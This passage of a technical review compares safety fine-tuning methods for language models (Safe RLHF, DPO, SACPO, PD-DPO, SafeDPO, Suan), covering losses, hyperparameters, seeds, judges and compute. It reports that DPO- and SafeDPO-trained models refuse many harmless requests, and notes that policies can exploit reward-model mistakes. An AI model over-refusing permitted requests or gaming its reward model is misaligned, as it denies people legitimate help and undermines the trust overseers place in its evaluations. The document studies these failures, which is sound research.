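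These calculations assume that every score can be adjusted freely. A real cost model uses the same weights for all responses and makes mistakes, including on about 15% of safety labels in the second and third rounds. Pandit and colleagues show two harmless replies that Safe RLHF's cost model misjudged. It scored one that mentioned lock-picking at 0.80 and one that warned against social engineering at 0.70, while their own model scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. But they attribute these errors to alarming keywords, which is a different problem from ranking.

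Two results from Dai and colleagues suggest that ranking is useful. A model trained only on harm rankings ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74.47% for the first-round cost model, which also learned from safety labels, so the two objectives seem to help each other. When the team used a plain safety classifier for the costs, the policy's harmlessness improved much less than with the combined model. Pandit and colleagues also use a classifier, but they train it on different data, so this result doesn't rule out their version. Keyword errors are a plausible cause of excessive refusals, but the ranking argument fails for the published loss.

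### How DPO can make both responses less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and that gap can grow while both probabilities fall. Suppose the preferred response drops from 50% to 10% and the rejected one from 50% to 0.01%. The ratio between them rises from 1 to 1,000, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41, even though almost 90% of the probability has moved to other responses.

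This is possible because the network uses the same weights for both responses. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

g_w·g_w − g_w·g_l for the preferred response, and
g_w·g_l − g_l·g_l for the rejected one.

If g_w·g_w is 1, g_w·g_l is 2 and g_l·g_l is 9, the changes are −1 for the preferred response and −7 for the rejected one. The policy learns the right order, but the preferred response still becomes less likely.

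*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can shift probability from both answers in a preference pair to an answer the reference model never chooses. In the paper's example, the reference model chooses answers y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never chooses y₃. The only preference pair ranks y₁ above y₂. DPO can end up with 10% on y₁, nothing on y₂ and 90% on y₃, because the loss is at its minimum whenever y₂ has zero probability.

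PPO avoids this in the example even though the reward model wrongly gives y₃ a score of 10 and y₁ a score of 1. PPO samples from the policy, so generating y₃ incurs the drift penalty, which is infinite because the reference model never produces y₃. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is finite and protects less. At β = 0.1, the 9-point difference leads PPO to favor y₃ unless the reference model makes y₃ at least e⁹⁰ times less likely than y₁, which is equivalent to 90 tokens that are each 2.7 times less likely.

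The constrained offline methods share DPO's weakness, because their losses constrain only the probability ratios between stored responses. In the toy problem, the right policy at λ = 0.5 gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. A policy that gives A 7.3%, B 2.7% and some third response 90% has the same loss. MoCAN's random labels stop the ratio from growing without limit, but they don't prevent this shift to other responses. In SACPO and PD-DPO, a larger λ requires a larger change in the ratio, which probably increases the risk of such a shift.

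### Early remedies for DPO

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on the Safe RLHF dataset. They recommend one of these, fine-tuning the model on safe responses before running DPO, so that the reference model already assigns them high probability. This reduces the mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the model generates.

They also filtered out pairs with two unsafe responses or two safe ones, to remove noisy or disputed preferences. They caution that this also discards good answers and hurts helpfulness. Removing both kinds of pair from the first round of Safe RLHF data would leave only 15% of it.

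In each of iterative DPO's four rounds, the policy generated new responses, a trained reward model scored them, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting preferences. The new data can correct the policy if it has drifted towards responses that the original data didn't cover. But this method brings back generation and a learned reward model, so the policy can again exploit the reward model's mistakes.

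These experiments used ordinary DPO and PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2 models. Xu and colleagues measured helpfulness and harm with the released Safe RLHF models, which could miss over-optimisation if they share flaws with the scorers used in training. The results help explain DPO's weakness, but they don't measure how often PPO-Lagrangian or a constrained offline method collapses.

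### Refusals and broken text in newer safety methods

More recent experiments include SafeDPO, from the constrained family. The full method swaps labels, discards pairs with two unsafe responses, and requires a wider gap between the two responses when only one is safe.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compared SafeDPO and three other methods on eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The other three included identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between responses instead of an ever-larger one, and their own method, Suan. They fine-tuned each model first on Alpaca, then on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF entries.

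The table averages their results across the eight models. HarmBench contains malicious requests, while XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that sound dangerous. AlpacaEval contains ordinary requests, and a language model rated the quality of the answers to them from 1 to 5.

| Training | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench | Quality, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
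| Alpaca only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO and SafeDPO produced the fewest unsafe answers but refused many harmless requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa built DPO's preference pairs from the safe and unsafe labels, with no preference for helpfulness, so its frequent refusals are unsurprising. The DPO result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a well-chosen constraint.

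SafeDPO also damaged some models in ways that refusals alone don't explain. Gemma-2 trained with SafeDPO scored 2.1 on AlpacaEval, below the base model's 2.8 before any instruction training. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 64% to 33%. On NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model can give several different answers to the same prompt, it scored 9.9 out of 10 for variety but 1.1 out of 5 for usefulness. The high variety probably reflects incoherence.

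The probability of preferred responses also fell sharply when Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2 with DPO or SafeDPO. Suan is meant to prevent this by penalising changes to each response separately. Its loss is

−log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) + τ) + β·Σ log cosh(½·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))),

where τ is a margin and the sum covers both responses.

In the earlier example, the preferred response falls to 10% and the rejected one to 0.01%. At β = 0.1, DPO still pushes the two log-probabilities apart with a strength of 0.033. At τ = 1, Suan's corresponding push has fallen to 0.0004, and its penalty pulls the preferred response back up with a strength of 0.033.

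The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on three benchmarks also used in the final evaluation but ran the other methods with published defaults. They didn't test PPO-Lagrangian, SACPO, PD-DPO or MoCAN. The measured refusals and drop in quality therefore apply to SafeDPO, and we only infer the risk for the other constrained offline methods from their similar loss functions.

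They also found that text quality collapsed when DPO trained Llama-3.1 with a very weak drift penalty. This made DPO's safety score meaningless, because an incoherent answer can't give useful instructions for a crime.

In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar breakdown in a generalised version of SafeDPO. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and scored it with the unified Safe RLHF models. Too large a safety penalty reduced helpfulness without further improving safety. Helpfulness and the share of harmless responses both collapsed when they put too much extra weight on pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser.

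The published formula suggests why. The weight on such a pair starts at e^(C(a+1))/s, where C is the safety penalty, a controls the extra emphasis and s is a constant. A pair whose responses have the same safety label starts at 2/s. Even at the best settings, C = 30 and a = 0.2, the first weight is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the second, so a few pairs could dominate training unless the code limits their influence. A policy that refused everything should have kept a high share of harmless responses, so the joint collapse looks more like degeneration than excessive caution.

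## How much do results depend on seeds and hyperparameters?

In both families of methods, results depend heavily on the cost threshold and the weight given to harm relative to helpfulness. There is much less evidence about the effect of the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, because the main papers mostly report one result per setting.

### What the developer has to choose

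Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training. Every method here needs a drift penalty β, a learning rate, a batch size and a number of passes through the data. The table lists the additional settings that control the balance between helpfulness and harm.

| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Threshold, initial λ, λ learning rate, length of the cost average, any cap on λ |
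| C-DPO | Threshold, initial λ, λ learning rate, number of rounds |
| MoCAN, PeCAN | Safety margin, number of prompts, responses per prompt |
| SACPO, fixed-λ PD-DPO | λ |
| P-SACPO | Large multiplier λ̄, mixing ratio q |
| PD-DPO-adaLag | Same as PPO-Lagrangian, plus when to stop |
| SafeDPO | Extra gap for pairs with one safe response |

PPO-Lagrangian also needs a PTX weight, a clip range, a critic learning rate and a sampling temperature. These settings make the method fragile only if results differ across reasonable values.

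### How the settings changed between Beaver rounds

Dai and colleagues changed several settings from one round of Safe RLHF to the next. The last column shows the defaults in the PKU-Alignment run script, which comes from the same codebase.

| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 | Run script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Initial λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| λ learning rate, α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
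| Initial effective step, α·λ² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Cap on λ | None listed | None listed | None listed | 5 |
| Drift penalty, β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| PTX weight | 8 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Clip range | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Policy learning rate | 9.65e-6 | 9.65e-6 | 9.65e-6 | 1e-5 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

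Some of these changes partly cancel out. In round two, the λ learning rate quadrupled but λ started at half its earlier value, so its first updates were about the same size as in round one. The threshold of −3 may also mean different things in rounds two and three, because each round had its own cost model and the two models need not share a scale.

The script differs more from Beaver-v1, with a λ learning rate ten times as high and a drift penalty a tenth as strong. Both changes make oscillation more likely. The script comes without results, so it provides no evidence on whether its defaults work better or worse than the Beaver settings.

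The changes between rounds show that the team tuned the method, but not that it is fragile, because the data, the reward and cost models, and the starting policy all changed at the same time. Demonstrating fragility would require repeating one round with a single setting changed, training several seeds of each version, and finding a difference larger than the spread between seeds.

There is some evidence of robustness. Chittepu and colleagues used the published Safe RLHF settings on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, changing the threshold for each. On Llama, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method they tried, so the settings can work on models other than Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues also state that hyperparameters had little effect on the accuracy of their reward and cost models, though they give no figures.

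### Seven fixed weights on cost

The closest thing to a sensitivity test in the Safe RLHF paper is the comparison with seven fixed cost weights mentioned earlier. These runs used reward shaping, training on r − νc with a constant ν, and Dai and colleagues plotted how often each model's answers beat Alpaca-7B's.

| ν | Share of weight on cost | Relative drift penalty | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
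| 0.01 | 1% | 0.99 | Helpfulness at the expense of safety |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.67 | Helpfulness at the expense of safety |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | Smaller improvement than Safe RLHF |
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | Smaller improvement than Safe RLHF |
| 5 | 83% | 0.17 | Safety at the expense of helpfulness |
| 10 | 91% | 0.09 | Safety at the expense of helpfulness |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 | Safety at the expense of helpfulness |

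The choice of weight matters, and the useful range seems to lie between 0.5 and 5. Safe RLHF's lead over fixed weights of 1 and 2 is harder to explain. In theory, the solution to the constrained problem is also the best policy at one fixed weight, so a well-chosen constant should do as well as an adjusted λ once training settles. The best constant may fall between the values tested, or changing λ during training may help PPO find a better policy. The lead could also be chance, since the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

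The drift penalty is another possible reason. Safe RLHF divides its combined score by 1 + λ but does not divide the drift penalty. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary PPO formula with the same β, their penalty was weaker relative to the score by a factor of 1 + ν, as the third column shows. At ν = 100, the penalty would barely hold the policy near the reference model. The comparison may therefore have varied both how the weight was set and the relative strength of the drift penalty.

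Instead of ν, Safe RLHF requires choosing a threshold, an initial λ and a λ learning rate. The paper doesn't vary these while holding everything else constant, so the comparison tests sensitivity only to ν.

### Thresholds for different base models

Chittepu and colleagues set the threshold at −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B. They explain that Llama already had a low average cost before safety training, so it could meet a stricter limit, while Qwen needed a looser one.

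That is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but the 4.8-point gap may not measure a difference in safety. The paper describes its cost model as a standard Bradley-Terry model, whose scores have no fixed zero. If each base model had its own cost model, part of the gap could come from a difference in their zero points.

The table gives the full results of the Llama calibration test described earlier. The test selected responses from a frozen model, so it shows how λ depends on the threshold but not how a PPO run would behave.

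| Threshold | Calibrated λ | Average cost | Margin below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 | 1.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 | 0.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 | 0.14 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 | 0.14 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 | 0.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 | 0.13 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 | 0.02 |
| −5.00 | Not achievable | – | – |

How sensitive λ is depends on where the threshold lies. Tightening the threshold from −3.75 to −4 raises λ by 0.34, while tightening it from −4.25 to −4.5 raises λ by almost 16. Near the limit of what the model can do, a small shift in the cost model's scores could change λ greatly. In this example, a cap of 5 on λ would also make the −4.5 threshold unreachable.

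How sensitive the results look also depends on the judge. On 1,024 test prompts, scores from the unified Safe RLHF reward and cost models differed clearly between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2, but ratings from GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This is plausible, but it's also possible that changing λ altered the scores more than the substance of the answers.

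### Tuning β and λ together offline

A value of λ that works at one β can be badly wrong at another. In the toy problem from the first section, with a threshold of −0.5, the right multiplier is 1 + 0.55β. At β = 1 it is 1.55, and the policy gives the dangerous answer 25% of the time. At β = 0.1 it is about 1.05. If a developer lowers β to 0.1 but keeps λ = 1.55, the policy gives the dangerous answer about once in 59,000 times and loses nearly all its reward.

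*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* describes a sensible procedure of fixing β first and then trying a wide range of β/λ. It reports that changing this ratio moved SACPO along a curve close to the best available trade-off. The main results are plots of win rates against the starting model.

The SACPO experiments used β = 0.1 when helpfulness came first and 0.01 when safety came first. These two numbers are not directly comparable. With helpfulness first, the final policy is proportional to

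π_ref·exp(r/β + λg/β),

where g is the safety score. β sets the strength of the helpfulness training, and β/λ sets the strength of the safety training. With safety first the roles swap, so the 0.01 corresponds to β/λ in the other order. If the second stage then uses a penalty of 0.1, the result should match a helpfulness-first model with β = 0.1 and λ = 10. Changing the second-stage penalty varies safety in one order and helpfulness in the other, so the two sets of experiments explore different trade-offs.

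Du and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for every method, so we can't tell from their results how sensitive PD-DPO is to it. In the previous section's example, text quality collapsed under a very weak drift penalty, which suggests that β can matter a lot.

### Mixing ratios

The three mixing ratios tested for P-SACPO, q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, would correspond to λ = 2.5, 5 and 7.5 if averaging weights worked exactly like averaging log-probabilities. These ratios are widely spaced, but testing more of them requires no further training.

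They also tried a simpler mixture, which averages a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for safety. P-SACPO did better. The same approximation suggests why. The simple mixture adds

((1 − q)·r + q·g)/β

to the reference model's log-probabilities, so more safety means less helpfulness training. P-SACPO adds (r + qλ̄g)/β, which keeps the helpfulness term at full strength for every q. A developer adjusting q in the simple mixture changes both goals at once, which makes the ratio harder to tune.

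### The helpful policy and the learning rate

PD-DPO and SACPO also depend on the helpful policy from the first stage. Du and colleagues trained this policy on less and less data, and the table gives the full results.

| Share of helpfulness data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 11.51 | −0.02 |
| 5% | 11.76 | −0.40 |
| 1% | 12.12 | −0.69 |

Both scores move steadily in the expected direction. If the amount of data had no effect, the four helpfulness scores would appear in this order only once in 24 times, so the trend is probably real even without repeated runs. The individual steps are less certain. Helpfulness differs by only 0.17 points between all the data and a tenth of it, and another seed might reverse that difference.

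The learning rate may have affected Du and colleagues' comparison of SafeDPO and PD-DPO. They trained SafeDPO at its published learning rate of 1e-6 and PD-DPO at 3e-5, both with a batch size of 8 and three passes through the data. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so PD-DPO could change its weights up to about 30 times as much. Du and colleagues also skipped SafeDPO's extra round of supervised fine-tuning but kept the settings meant to follow it. These choices could partly explain SafeDPO's weaker results, and a few SafeDPO runs at higher learning rates would test this.

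### What a new seed changes

In PPO-Lagrangian, the seed affects the order of the prompts and every response the policy samples. Those responses determine the next policy update and the next value of λ, so a small early difference can grow. Repeating the whole pipeline with a new seed would also change the reward and cost models, because Dai and colleagues start each model's output layer from random weights.

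A DPO stage has fewer sources of randomness than PPO-Lagrangian. The responses are fixed and the policy starts from a trained model, so the seed mainly changes the order of the pairs. MoCAN adds random preference labels, and PeCAN's adapters use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. SACPO and fixed-λ PD-DPO should therefore vary less between seeds than PPO-Lagrangian, though this is a prediction from how the methods work rather than a measured result.

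### Do the papers report repeated runs?

Dai and colleagues don't state how many times they trained each model or report any spread across seeds. They argue that choosing among saved checkpoints reduces the effect of randomness and makes comparisons fairer. This can recover a good model from a run that went wrong late in training, but it doesn't show how much a second run would differ.

The ablation tables in Du and colleagues give one score per setting, without error bars. The SACPO paper reports its significance tests in an appendix. In general, a significance test on judged responses accounts for the limited number of prompts, but it accounts for randomness in training only if it includes several separately trained models.

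Chittepu and colleagues suggest bootstrapping λ, which means recalculating it on many random resamples of the calibration prompts, and then using a value from the upper end of the resulting range to be cautious. Bootstrapping measures how much λ depends on the choice of prompts, but not how much it depends on the seed, because no policy is retrained.

The PKU-Alignment script sets its seed to 42, which helps others repeat the run but doesn't show how much the result would vary with other seeds. Spoor and colleagues averaged over 10 seeds when they compared fixed multipliers on simulated robots, where training takes much less compute.

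Du and colleagues trained PD-DPO-adaLag at thresholds of 1.495 and 1.5, which are so close that the two runs are nearly repeats. Their scores differed by 5.7 points on helpfulness and 1.5 on cost. Treating the runs as repeats gives an estimated standard deviation of 4.0 points for helpfulness and 1.1 for cost (the difference divided by √2). An estimate from two runs is very uncertain, and the true spread could be less than half as large or many times larger. Still, a gap this wide is a good reason to repeat the experiment before trusting either score.

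### How many runs are enough?

More test prompts can't replace more training runs. Suppose a method's true rate of harmful responses has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds. With 1,024 prompts and a rate near 50%, the choice of prompts adds a standard error of about 1.6 points, for a combined standard deviation of 3.4. Four times as many prompts would lower that only to 3.1.

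To compare two methods, let s be the standard deviation between seeds and d the true difference between their averages. The number of runs needed for each method is roughly

n = 16·(s/d)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The formula slightly overstates the chance of detection for small samples, so the table uses the exact calculation for a t-test, the standard test for comparing two averages.

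| True difference | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| Half the standard deviation | 64 |
| Equal to the standard deviation | 17 |
| Twice the standard deviation | 6 |
| Three times the standard deviation | 4 |

With three seeds per method, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of about three standard deviations or more. If the true standard deviation of helpfulness between PD-DPO-adaLag runs were 4 points, detecting a 2-point improvement would take 64 runs of each method.

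This kind of testing takes less compute with offline methods. At the rates estimated earlier, 17 second-stage DPO runs would take about 255 GPU hours, compared with 1,360 to 2,720 for 17 runs of PPO-Lagrangian. A team could start with five runs of each method to estimate the spread. With so few runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the team should plan for more runs than the first estimate suggests.

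## Does the cheaper training produce an equally good model?

Whether offline training produces an equally good model depends on which offline method a developer uses and how much new data the online method gets. When GPT-4 rated the answers, SACPO did better than one round of Safe RLHF on the same preference dataset. But Beaver-v3, which was trained with three rounds of Safe RLHF and fresh data, beat the offline method PD-DPO on the main safety test. Safe RLHF also beat SafeDPO when both started from the same model.

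### SACPO against one round of Safe RLHF

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* gives the most complete set of numbers. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, the shared starting model. It judged helpfulness on ordinary requests from AlpacaEval and harmlessness on risky prompts from the Safe RLHF study. The table shows some of the win rates.

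| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Safe RLHF, one round (Beaver-v1) | 0.596 | 0.692 |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| DPO on safety only | 0.605 | 0.811 |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.572 |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 0.722 | 0.697 |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 0.627 | 0.793 |
| KTO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety, β/λ = 0.025 | 0.725 | 0.789 |
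| P-SACPO, q = 0.75 | 0.764 | 0.768 |

At β/λ = 0.05, SACPO is about as harmless as Beaver-v1, and its helpfulness win rate is 13 points higher. More surprisingly, DPO on safety labels alone matches Beaver-v1 on helpfulness and beats it by 12 points on harmlessness, after a single training run.

Nine of the 19 SACPO and P-SACPO models tested beat Beaver-v1 on both measures. Quoting only the best of the 19 would be unfair, because they were compared with a single Beaver-v1 model. None of the four models that used KTO for the safety stage beat Beaver-v1 on both measures, which fits the paper's conclusion about that combination.

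The paper also reports standard deviations, nearly all of them 0.015 or less, and presents them as significance testing. They come from having GPT-4 judge each response three times. They show that GPT-4's judgments are mostly consistent, but they don't account for variation from the choice of prompts or the training seed. For instance, if each win rate came from 100 prompts and the two rates were independent, the 11-point harmlessness gap between Beaver-v1 and SACPO at β/λ = 0.025 would be slightly less than two standard errors. The pattern across nine models is stronger evidence than any single gap.

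### PD-DPO against Beaver-v3

Offline training looks weaker when compared with Beaver-v3. Du and colleagues found that Beaver-v3 did better than every version of PD-DPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, both in scores from the first-round Beaver reward and cost models and in Elo ratings based on GPT-4's judgements. (Elo ratings combine the wins and losses from pairwise comparisons into one rating per model.) The paper plots these results without listing the values, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

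PD-DPO came out ahead on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The paper claims state-of-the-art performance on both datasets, but on PKU-SafeRLHF this holds only if Beaver-v3 is left out of the comparison. Du and colleagues defend the claim by arguing that Beaver-v3 needs far more memory and computation, and that DPO and RLHF have a similar trade-off in general. PD-DPO's lower memory and computation needs are a reasonable case for using it, but they don't show that it performs as well as Beaver-v3.

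Du and colleagues also describe a PD-DPO run with λ = 5 that had a different outcome. It produced the most helpful of the four models compared (the others were Alpaca-7B, SafeDPO and Beaver-v3), but Beaver-v3 was more harmless. The run used a learning rate of 1e-6 and five passes through the data, compared with 3e-5 and three passes for the λ = 1 to 4 models. Its learning rate times passes was therefore about 18 times smaller, which probably left the policy closer to its starting point. A policy that moves less should lose less helpfulness and gain less safety.

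One sample answer in the SACPO paper suggests how a model can be very safe and still do badly on truthfulness. Given the claim that the crime rate of the poor is always high, Beaver-v3 replied that "Poverty does not cause crime; it is a consequence of it." The two SACPO models replied that the issue is complex and that poverty is a risk factor but doesn't determine what a person does. The example was selected for the paper, so it is only an illustration.

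### Safe RLHF and SafeDPO from the same starting model

Chittepu and colleagues trained both Safe RLHF and SafeDPO themselves, from the same 3-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Neither method relied on a downloaded model or had extra rounds of labelling, which were two problems with the Beaver-v3 comparison. For Llama, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness when scored by both the unified Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini. This paper, too, plots the scores without listing them.

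This is good evidence that online training can beat SafeDPO, but much weaker evidence about other offline methods, because SafeDPO was not a strong baseline. It did no better than generating several responses from a frozen model and returning the one with the highest r − λc. The Beaver models scored the selected responses as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods about equal.

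SafeDPO is designed to rule out every unsafe response, while Safe RLHF limits only the average harmfulness score across responses. If SafeDPO produces a less helpful model, part of the loss may come from this stricter rule rather than from offline training.

### Problems with the judges

The Beaver models are not an independent test of Beaver-v3, because it descends from Beaver-v1, which was trained with the first-round reward and cost models. Beaver-v3 could have kept any habits that Beaver-v1 learned because they scored well on those models. PD-DPO has a weaker link to them, since it was trained on similar human labels but never on the models' scores.

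The unified models are no more independent than the first-round models, because Dai and colleagues used them to help choose which checkpoints to keep. Even so, the λ = 5 run of PD-DPO beat Beaver-v3 on helpfulness when the unified reward model was the judge. GPT-4 also rated Beaver-v3 ahead on the PKU-SafeRLHF test, as the first-round models did. Using judges connected to Beaver-v3 may have widened the gap, but it doesn't explain all of it.

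GPT-4's harmlessness scores are also flawed, because they partly measure helpfulness. Du and colleagues and the SACPO paper used nearly the same instructions for judging harmlessness, which they took from the Safe RLHF study. Under these instructions, a response that is already safe should also try to offer more helpful information, so the more informative of two safe answers should win on "harmlessness".

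The opposite mix-up also happens, as Du and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to rate safer models as more helpful when the prompts are sensitive. Both teams avoided this by judging helpfulness on AlpacaEval, whose requests are mostly innocuous. But a model can then refuse every sensitive question, including the harmless ones, without losing any helpfulness points. Chittepu and colleagues used the same test prompts for both ratings, so Safe RLHF's safety may have raised its helpfulness score from GPT-4o-mini. However, the unified Beaver models score the two qualities almost independently, and they also rank Safe RLHF first.

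The teams' GPT-4 ratings aren't interchangeable either, because the SACPO team asked for the scores before the explanation, while Du and colleagues asked for the explanation first. A win rate from one paper therefore can't be compared with an Elo rating from the other.

### What three rounds of training add

The SACPO paper describes its data as equivalent to Beaver-v1's and less favourable than the data used for Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. PD-DPO also lacked anything comparable to the fresh labels and attack prompts used for those two later models. The table sorts the 7-billion-parameter models by training method and data.

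| | About one round of labels | Three rounds of labels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v3 |
| Offline | SACPO, PD-DPO | Missing |

The results are consistent with data explaining most of the difference between the models. The offline model won with one round of labels, and only Beaver-v3, which had three rounds, beat an offline method. If so, DPO-style training gets much of the available safety with relatively little compute, and Beaver-v3's lead comes from fresh labels that would have helped any method.

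The other reading is that online training has an advantage of its own, because the policy gets scores for the responses it writes. Xu and colleagues described DPO's tendency to drift towards responses outside its dataset, which could explain this advantage. The SafeDPO result also supports this reading, with the reservations above. Beaver-v1's loss to SACPO is harder to reconcile with it, unless that PPO run was poorly tuned or GPT-4 misjudged the comparison.

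There is also a third possible cause, which needs neither new labels nor better learning. Each ideal round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp((r − λc)/β), and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round. If the scores and λ stayed the same, three rounds would give

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(3·(r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/β).

Three rounds produce the same policy as one round with a third of the drift penalty. In the toy problem at λ = 1.5, the dangerous answer falls from 27% of responses after one round to 5% after three. An offline method could get this benefit by lowering the drift penalty β, so some of Beaver-v3's advantage may simply come from being allowed to move further from Alpaca-7B.

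The data explanation seems the best one to test first, since it accounts for both 7-billion-parameter comparisons. But those comparisons come from two papers with different offline methods and judging procedures, and they can't separate the three causes.

### How much does equal quality cost?

Offline training seems to need considerably less compute to match the quality of Beaver-v1, as rated by GPT-4. By the earlier estimates, the single DPO run on safety labels would take about 15 GPU hours and a two-stage SACPO model about 30, compared with a reported 80 to 160 for a round of Safe RLHF. The SACPO paper reports using eight 80 GB A100s, much the same hardware as Safe RLHF, but doesn't give running times.

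A developer also has to find a good λ. A sweep with one helpful policy and four safety stages would take about 75 GPU hours, slightly less than the shortest reported round of Safe RLHF. The four SACPO rows in the table form such a sweep, so by this estimate they are close to an equal-compute comparison. Three of the four beat Beaver-v1 on both measures. However, the offline estimate assumes efficient training, and a faster PPO system could remove most of the difference.

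Nobody yet knows what it would cost to match Beaver-v3's quality with offline training. None of the PD-DPO models did so on the PKU-SafeRLHF test, and their results don't show how much more training or data they would have needed. Any cost comparison between PD-DPO and Beaver-v3 is therefore between models of different quality.

### A comparison at equal data and equal GPU hours

None of these comparisons was designed to keep both data and GPU hours equal. The SACPO experiment comes closest to equal data. It also comes closest to equal compute, but only by estimate. Chittepu and colleagues started from the same model but used different numbers of GPUs.

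A proper test would start every method from the same checkpoint, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their experiments with smaller models. The methods would share one pool of prompts and human labels, including the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF needs for its cost model. The GPU budget would have to cover everything from training the reward and cost models to running the settings that failed. Every method would also have to run on the same chips with an efficient generation engine, because otherwise the result would partly measure the quality of the PPO software.

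Researchers should also use each method to train several models with different trade-offs between helpfulness and harm. They could then compare helpfulness at the same rate of harmful responses, without having to decide whether a safer model is better than a more helpful one. They would need to choose λ and the checkpoints on separate validation prompts, repeat the runs with several seeds, and use blinded human judges for at least part of the evaluation. The test prompts should include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

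A cheaper first step would be to fill the missing cell in the table by running two DPO stages on all 95,158 pairs from the three Safe RLHF rounds. By the same estimates, this would take about 91 GPU hours, compared with 240 to 480 for three rounds of PPO-Lagrangian. If the resulting model matched Beaver-v3, the case that online training is inherently better would be much weaker. A worse result would be harder to interpret, because the later responses came from Beaver models and not from the offline policy. Labeling fresh responses from that policy in rounds two and three would cost about $47,000 at the original 74 cents per pair, far more than the GPU time.
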